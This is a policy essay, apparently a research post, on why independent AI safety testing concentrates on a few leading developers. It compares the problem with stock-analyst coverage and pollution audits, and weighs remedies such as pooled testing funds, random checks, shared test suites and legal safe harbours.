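danielms may well be right that only the leading companies could soon build an AI that improves itself beyond control. But criminals don't need one to break into a bank or make sexual images of a classmate. The argument also supports only some kinds of scrutiny of the leading companies. If the danger comes from internal research, testers should study unreleased models and how staff use them. One more test of a public chatbot would do little about it.

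### Reasons that have little to do with risk

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which control access to their models and largely decide who pays for the tests. An evaluator can't examine a small closed developer without an invitation, so it will probably examine a company that has invited it. Researchers who investigate a model uninvited may lose access or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

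This doesn't explain why testers neglect some open-weight models, since they can download those without an invitation. Deadlines may be part of the reason. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers give evaluators extremely little time. SecureBio got GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before its release. An evaluator that has to set aside other work at short notice to test an OpenAI model will find it hard to plan months of work on a less prominent one.

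An evaluator also has to negotiate a contract, meet the company's security requirements and learn its systems before it can test a new closed developer's models. Suppose this takes eight weeks and testing each model takes four. An evaluator that already works with OpenAI could test three of its models in the 12 weeks it would need for one model from a new startup. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a designated contact at each company to save time, but a startup with five safety staff would find it much harder than Google to spare someone as the contact.

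Money probably adds to the imbalance. Leading companies can pay for outside evaluations, and Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight labs struggle to raise capital because they give their models away. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes don't name the outside evaluators, so even a developer that wants to pay for a test may not know whom to ask.

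Evaluators and the leading companies also tend to know each other. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with those companies' staff and contractors. They cite a warning that shared friendships and ideas could produce a "monoculture". A former OpenAI employee is probably more likely to be invited there, and may also share the company's views about which risks matter. But someone who has never worked at a leading lab may not know enough to test its models well.

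Lobbying has probably played a part too. MacCarthy (2026) attributes the apparent exemption of open-weight models from the White House's testing scheme partly to a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. The campaign's success isn't evidence that these models are safe, though there may be good arguments for the exemption. Congress could also increase demand for testers at the largest companies. Kalkar and colleagues describe a July 2026 bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo an independent assessment every six months.

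### Why analysts crowd onto the same stocks

Stock analysts would probably concentrate on famous companies even if every company cost the same to study. In 2017, the most-covered 5% of American stocks drew about 25% of analysts' earnings forecasts, according to *Crowded stock coverage* (Martineau and Zoican, 2019). PayPal had 42 forecasts, while the median company in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American stocks, had four. The gap also tends to widen. Between 1984 and 2017, the largest companies gained an average of 0.35 analysts a year, and the smallest gained almost none.

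Martineau and Zoican explain this with a model in which analysts compete for investors' limited attention. Investors find it easier to learn about a stock that many analysts cover, so they give it more attention, which attracts more analysts. In their example, nine analysts cover a star stock and nobody covers an ordinary one. Suppose investors give the star 80% of their attention and would give the ordinary stock only 4%, even if it had an analyst. A tenth analyst on the star would get a tenth of the 80%, or 8%, which is twice what that analyst would get by covering the ordinary stock alone.

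In Martineau and Zoican's model, each extra analyst on the same stock helps investors less than the one before. Some crowding is still useful, because investors want to know more about riskier companies, but they conclude that analysts crowd together more than investors would choose. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much real investors lose. Large companies may also attract analysts because they publish better accounts, which makes them easier to study.

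AI testers have similar incentives. More people will read a new finding about ChatGPT than the first test of an obscure companion app, and they can compare it with earlier results. Models from outside the three leading developers can also attract repeated testing, as GLM-5.3 did with hacking tests. Repeating a safety test is probably more useful than repeating an earnings forecast, because actual earnings soon show which analysts were wrong, while a model's hidden flaw might go unnoticed for years.

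### An eighth test or a first one?

Suppose a tester can either run an eighth test of a leading model or the first serious test of a widely used model that nobody has examined. The value of each test is roughly:

chance of finding a serious new flaw × chance that someone acts on it × harm avoided

The figures below are invented. Each model starts with a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and any one test catches that flaw, if it exists, 40% of the time. The first test of the unexamined model has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw (0.5 × 0.4).

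The leading model has already passed seven tests, so it probably doesn't have the flaw. The chance that the flaw exists and all seven tests missed it is 0.5 × 0.6⁷, or about 1.4%. The chance that the flaw doesn't exist is 50%. Given seven clean results, the chance that the model has the flaw is:

0.014 / (0.014 + 0.5) ≈ 2.7%

The eighth test would catch it 40% of the time, so its chance of finding anything is about 1.1%.

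Next, suppose the leading developer would act on a bad result 80% of the time, and that doing so would avoid $300 million of harm because its model is so capable. For the unexamined model, there is only a 25% chance that anyone would act, and this would avoid $100 million of harm. The two tests are then worth:

- eighth test of the leading model: 0.011 × 0.8 × $300 million ≈ $2.6 million
- first test of the unexamined model: 0.2 × 0.25 × $100 million = $5 million

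The first test is worth about twice as much, even though the flaw would do less damage and people are much less likely to act on the result. But this estimate is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

| Changed assumption | Leading model | Unexamined model |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.6 million | $5 million |
| Fixing the leading model's flaw avoids $1 billion of harm | $8.7 million | $5 million |
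| The chance that anyone acts on the unexamined model's result is 10% | $2.6 million | $2 million |
| The unexamined model has only a 20% chance of a serious flaw | $2.6 million | $2 million |
| The first test takes as long as two more tests of the leading model | $4.2 million for both | $5 million |
| The eighth test covers a danger that the other seven ignored | $48 million | $5 million |

People who expect the most advanced AI to cause a catastrophe will think $1 billion is far too low, and they will usually prefer to test the leading model. But the test has to be able to detect the danger they fear. The risk that a company might lose control of its AI doesn't make it valuable to test an eighth time whether its chatbot refuses rude requests.

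The chance that someone will act on a test result is hard to judge. An open-weight developer can't recall copies of its model, and criminals can ignore the result. But the developer's customers can switch to another model. DoorDash said it could do this almost immediately for most of the Chinese models it used. A test could be worthwhile if such customers learn the result, even if the developer does nothing.

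The last row matters most for the leading three. The 1.1% figure applies only if all eight tests look for the same flaw and each has an independent chance of finding it. Seven tests for hacking would reveal very little about biology, so an eighth test that covered biology would in effect be the first. A new version of a model can also introduce new flaws. The missing refusals that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra were new, so seven clean tests of its predecessors would not have justified skipping SecureBio's test.

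## Which remedies could widen scrutiny, and how have similar ones worked in finance?

A first test of a neglected model can be worth more than another test of a leading one, but someone has to choose the model and pay for the test. Stock exchanges and regulators have tried several ways to get analysts to cover neglected companies, with mixed results. Some small companies bought coverage and seem to have gained from it, while a sponsored scheme in Singapore achieved little. The best results come from outside finance, in India, where researchers prevented polluting factories from choosing their own auditors. AI testing could adopt parts of these schemes, and it also has some cheap options of its own.

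### Developers paying for their own tests

A neglected developer could hire a tester if it has the money and wants the scrutiny. Small listed companies have long done something similar by paying analysts to cover them. Kirk (2011), in *Research for sale*, found that more than 500 American companies had done so since 1999. The buyers tended to be companies that investors knew little about and whose shares rarely changed hands. These companies had a lot to gain from coverage but were unlikely to get it for free.

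Share prices moved in the two days after a paid report came out, so investors seem to have learned something from it. After coverage began, institutions bought more of the companies' shares, the shares became easier to trade, and more brokers' analysts started following the companies without payment. This last result is the most encouraging for AI, because a paid test of an obscure model might lead others to study it too. But companies may have bought coverage when they were about to grow anyway, so the coverage may not have caused all of these improvements.

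Testers may flatter the developers that pay them, but evidence from paid-for stock research gives some reassurance. *Worth the hype*, by Billings, Buslepp and Huston, found no significant bias in paid-for earnings forecasts, and found that share prices fell when a paid analyst published an unfavourable recommendation. Kirk's results were strongest for a research firm that had rules to limit conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want similar rules for AI auditors, including disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer.

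Credit ratings are a less encouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues describe how securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings, which collapsed along with the housing market. The flaws in these securities stayed hidden for years, as flaws in an AI model can, so a safety test is probably more like a credit rating than an earnings forecast.

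### What Singapore got for sponsoring coverage

Some stock exchanges have organised analyst coverage for neglected companies, an approach the Singapore Exchange pioneered. Each participating broker needed at least three analysts with three years' experience each. For each company, it had to publish an opening report, two reports on the company's results and two further updates. From 2004 to 2007, 13 brokers produced 3,155 reports on 154 companies, according to *Exchange-sponsored analyst coverage* (Gao, Shivakumar and Sidhu, 2018).

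The scheme created coverage, but it wasn't very good. Gao and colleagues found that sponsored analysts were no more biased than analysts who chose which companies to cover, but their forecasts were less accurate. At best, the sponsored companies' shares became slightly easier to trade. One reason may be that brokers didn't take the work seriously. According to anecdotes in The Edge Singapore, some brokers hired fairly junior analysts for sponsored coverage and dropped the companies when the funding ended.

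A later version of the scheme left out buy and sell recommendations, apparently because some companies disliked paying for a "sell" rating. IR Impact's *New equity research offerings in Asia* (2009) reports that Mak Yuen Teen, a governance expert at the National University of Singapore, wrote to a newspaper to criticise the omission. A sponsored AI test could go wrong in the same way if the tester described what a model can do but not whether its safeguards had failed.

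Malaysia's results look a little better. Its exchange started a similar scheme in 2005. *Sponsored Analyst Coverage* found that companies with more frequent analyst reports had more trading in their shares, especially when outsiders knew little about the company. But the analysts may have written more about shares that people were already trading.

Voluntary schemes can also miss the companies that most need scrutiny. Among Singaporean companies without analyst coverage, those with steadier share prices and better recent returns were more likely to join. AI developers with weak safeguards would probably stay out too.

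### The Gujarat experiment

A developer that chooses its tester can choose a lenient one, as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat could with their auditors. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

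Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this. Their two-year experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed the rules for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
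- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often putting them just below it. Under the new rules, they were 80% less likely to do this. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once were more honest under the new ones, so reporting didn't improve just because the experiment attracted more honest people.

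The plants also polluted less, with average emissions falling by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. For example, an auditor with a higher fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover an honest audit. The new rules also didn't reach plants that ignored the audit requirement, and about three in ten plants in each group filed no report in a typical year.

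Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for AI. The law would require companies to pay into a common fund on a sliding scale, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the testers. A company could object that a tester was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it couldn't choose its own. Some of the money would pay for repeating tests. American drug companies have likewise paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. An AI fund would address two causes of neglect, small developers' lack of money and testers' need for an invitation.

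But AI testing is harder to standardise than pollution measurement. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all used the same methods. AI has far fewer good testers, and two honest teams can get different results from the same model. An administrator could choose randomly among testers who know the subject, and start with tests that a second team can easily repeat, such as checking whether a model refuses a fixed set of requests.

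Enforcement is a bigger problem. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but no American state can do anything comparable to a developer in China that gives its model away.

### Public money, and Europe's experiment with research fees

Taxpayers could pay for tests that developers won't fund. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that everyone benefits from a good test, but the people who build it capture only part of the benefit, so they spend too little on it. For example, if the benefit grows with the square root of spending, someone who captures a fifth of it will spend only a twenty-fifth of the ideal amount.

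Governments already test some open-weight models, and they could also subsidise independent testers. Singapore now subsidises stock analysts, partly to get more small and medium-sized companies covered. It pays 70% of a new graduate's salary and 50% of a returning analyst's for two years. The Edge Singapore reports that employers get the money only if they meet targets for the number and quality of reports. This condition might prevent some of the earlier scheme's problems, although a target for the number of reports could encourage hasty ones.

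The main objection to public funding is that governments have political priorities. For example, CAISI's published assessments concentrate on Chinese models. A government could instead pay independent testers and publish the rule for choosing which models to test.

European regulators tried to improve stock research by changing who paid for it. Brokers used to include research in the fees they charged fund managers for trading. In January 2018, a set of EU rules called MiFID II made fund managers pay for research separately. Most managers paid for it themselves rather than charging their clients, so they bought less.

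Economists agree that large companies lost analysts, but disagree about small ones:

- Guo and Mota (2021), in *Should information be sold separately?*, found that the losses were concentrated in large companies, and that small and medium-sized ones did not contribute to the fall.
- Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms*, compared European companies with North American ones and found that smaller companies suffered more. Euromoney's *More than 300 European firms have lost all sell-side coverage* reported on this research.
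- Another paper found no evidence that small companies had lost coverage relative to large ones, as Investment Executive reported.

The remaining forecasts became more accurate, according to studies by Guo and Mota and by Fang and colleagues. Some of the lost research probably duplicated other analysts' work.

Fu, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023) found in *Research unbundling and market liquidity* that, after unbundling, coverage on London's Main Market fell from 9.1 analysts per company to 8.0. On AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, it rose by 6.3%, from about 1.5 analysts per company. The researchers give two likely reasons for the difference. Some analysts moved to smaller companies as demand for research on large ones fell, and AIM companies must keep an official adviser, which often publishes research on them.

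Investors still blamed the rules for harming small companies. In a 2021 survey cited by Fu and colleagues, 78% of institutional investors wanted small companies exempted. The European Commission had already proposed an exemption in July 2020 for companies worth less than €1 billion, according to the EU's markets regulator (ESMA, 2020). The EU later loosened the rules through its Listing Act.

In Britain, a review published in July 2023 concluded that paying for research separately from trading had contributed to less and poorer research on thinly traded companies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) let investment firms combine the payments again from August 2024, according to the law firm Burness Paull. The FCA's *PS25/4* extended this option to fund managers in May 2025. GRIP's *FCA policy statement PS25/4* noted that it was unclear how many would use it.

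The clearest lesson for AI is that if a law stopped developers from paying testers, there would probably be less testing overall unless someone else paid. But some analysts moved to AIM, London's market for smaller companies, which suggests that AI testers might also look at smaller developers if repeated tests of leading models paid less well.

### Shared tests and a common format

A shared test suite is a standard set of tests that any developer or outsider can run. One team builds it so that everyone else doesn't have to start from scratch, which helps small developers most.

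The figures in this example are invented. A large developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and a small one has $10 million. A full set of safety tests costs any developer $500,000. A shared suite costs $5 million to build, which 200 developers split equally, and each pays another $15,000 to run it, for a total of $40,000 per developer.

| Arrangement | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
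| Full tests for everyone | $500,000 (0.0025% of revenue) | $500,000 (5%) |
| Shared suite only | $40,000 (0.0002%) | $40,000 (0.4%) |
| Shared suite for everyone, with full tests for large developers and for the 10% of small ones that do badly | $540,000 (0.0027%) | $90,000 on average (0.9%) |
| Full tests for 10 large and 100 small developers, paid from a fund in proportion to revenue | $5.5 million (0.027%) | $2,700 (0.027%) |

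The tiered duty in the third row keeps costs low for most small developers, but a small developer that does badly would owe $540,000, or 5.4% of its revenue. A fund could cover this. The fund in the last row would be the cheapest option for small developers, but large developers would pay for nearly all of the small developers' tests. The large developers would probably object, although the fee is tiny compared with their revenue.

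Common reporting formats would make results easier to use. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, mostly on general benchmarks rather than safety tests. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported comparable results, these differed by more than 5% about half the time. The reports also left out details needed to repeat the tests, and developers' own reports left out more than outsiders' did.

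Reuel and colleagues' system automatically collects existing results and shows what is missing. This suits small developers, who may not have time to fill in another form, but the system can't provide results for tests that nobody ran.

Fixed test suites also become less useful over time. Esposito and Zhang point out that a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to a model's ability. A question that every model answers correctly can't distinguish between them. Developers may also train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Models outscored people on one well-known suite, SuperGLUE, after only 18 months. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping the questions secret, having experts continually replace them, and publishing the procedures.

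Tests losing their usefulness is probably less of a problem for neglected developers at first. Many of their models are weaker than the leading ones, so questions that are too easy for GPT-6.2 Astra could still reveal differences between them. A test of whether a model refuses to make fake nude images also remains useful even when the best models pass it. Training on the questions would still make the results unreliable, so the suite would need to keep some of them secret.

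### Checking new releases at random

If testers chose some models at random, they would reach developers that nobody had thought to test, and no developer could be sure that its model would escape attention.

Suppose a government draws 60 models a year at random from 1,200 new releases that have passed some minimum number of downloads. If 5% of these releases have a serious flaw that the tests can reliably detect, the chance of finding at least one is:

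1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If all 60 models passed, we could be fairly confident that the flaw affected fewer than 5% of the releases. Invited tests and incident records can't support this kind of estimate because both miss many developers. Running the shared suite on all 60 models would cost $900,000 at the hypothetical price of $15,000 each.

The repeat visits in Gujarat are the closest precedent, but they covered 20% of readings. Each model here has only a 5% chance of selection, so the deterrent would be weaker. Many random checks would also be wasted on harmless models. The government could reduce this waste by selecting heavily downloaded models more often and correcting for that when it estimates how common a flaw is.

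This works best for open-weight models. An ordinary account on a closed service reveals less, but it may be enough for a companion app, where the main question is how the app treats users.

### Conditions set by platforms and government buyers

The AIM market shows that a platform can set conditions for the companies it lists. Its rules don't require an adviser to publish research, but about three quarters of AIM companies use the same firm as adviser and broker, and many of these firms have research teams. Fu and colleagues found that an AIM company's shares became easier to trade when its adviser published research on it. AIM companies still had about 1.5 analysts each, so this arrangement provides only a little coverage.

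Hugging Face could similarly require results from a shared test suite once a model passes, say, 100,000 downloads. The developer would pay for the tests, or Hugging Face could run them itself. A download threshold would exempt most hobbyists but cover popular small models that fall below compute thresholds.

Developers could avoid the condition by moving their models to another site, but avoiding it would be harder if companies that run open-weight models for customers adopted it too. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon and Microsoft among these companies, along with specialists such as Together AI. Someone who wants a model for crime could still get one elsewhere, but many ordinary businesses would see the test results before choosing a model.

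Government buyers can also ask for tests. NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations when the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, procures AI for its USAi programme. Brundage and colleagues want audits to become a condition of public contracts, with stronger requirements for health and defence. Such conditions give a developer that hopes for a large contract good reason to pay for tests, but they have much less influence on one that gives its model away or makes companion apps for teenagers.

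### Legal protection for people who test

Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for outside researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. It would cost very little public money and would help most with closed products. For example, a researcher who poses as a child to test a companion app may well be breaking its terms of use.

Attackers could pretend to be researchers, so the protection needs conditions. For instance, it could apply only to people who report serious flaws promptly and don't keep other users' data.

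Developers may also need legal protection when they test their own models. If an open-weight developer publishes a flaw it found, someone could later use that report against it in court, so the developer may decide that it is safer not to test. A safe harbour could stop courts from treating the test itself as evidence of wrongdoing, while leaving the developer responsible for harm it ignored. There is only indirect evidence from finance that this would help. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason some listed companies never publish earnings forecasts.

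Connecticut is trying a limited version through a pilot programme, in which companies that pass an independent check can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a different bargain for the leading American developers, which want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly release capable open-weight models after independent risk tests. This could give businesses tested alternatives to Qwen and DeepSeek, but it wouldn't get anyone to test those models, and it might even draw more testers towards the leading companies.

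### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed group of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. A careful but little-known developer could use a trusted IVO's report to distinguish itself from careless rivals. The developer usually pays the IVO, although a pooled fund could pay instead.

California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official status as independent verification organisations, but it doesn't require any developer to hire one. Connecticut's pilot, also voluntary, will approve up to five. Voluntary checks will probably attract developers that expect to pass, as Singapore's scheme attracted companies with better recent returns. The compulsory checks, such as Illinois's audits and those proposed in the bill before Congress, apply only to the largest developers.

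Kalkar and colleagues object to this focus and would rather have IVOs check particular uses of AI where the possible harm justifies it. For example, if a small company builds a school tutor on a leading developer's model, an IVO should check how the tutor works with pupils, because tests of the underlying model can't show this. This approach would reach many small companies that don't train models.

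It would also need many more testers. Few people are qualified, and some of them could be busy evaluating Anthropic and OpenAI, which promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues suggest spending part of the pooled fund on training and on grants for new testers. They would also adjust the paperwork to an IVO's size, so that a small one would declare its conflicts of interest but not need to set up a compliance department.

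### Which developers each remedy would reach

The table gives a rough judgement for each of the four groups of developers, with Alibaba among the open-weight ones.

| Remedy | Leading three | Other large companies | Best-known open-weight developers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests paid for by the developer | Already common | If they choose | If they choose | Few could afford full tests |
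| Pooled fund with assigned testers | Yes, if the law requires it | Yes, if the law requires it | Only where the law can reach them | Only with low fees |
| Publicly funded tests | With consent for the deepest access | With consent for the deepest access | Yes, without consent | Yes, for open models and public apps |
| Shared suites and formats | Little added | Some benefit | Yes | Yes, with the largest saving |
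| Random checks | Little added | Some benefit | Yes | Yes, for releases on the list |
| Conditions set by hosting platforms | Only for their open models | Only for their open models | Yes | Only if they use those platforms |
| Conditions set by government buyers | Yes | Yes | Only if they want contracts | Rarely |
| Legal protection | Yes, for outside researchers | Yes, for outside researchers | Yes, for researchers and for developers that test | Yes, especially for tests of companion apps |
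| Independent verification organisations | Yes | Yes | If they volunteer | Yes, if checks are cheap or cover particular uses |
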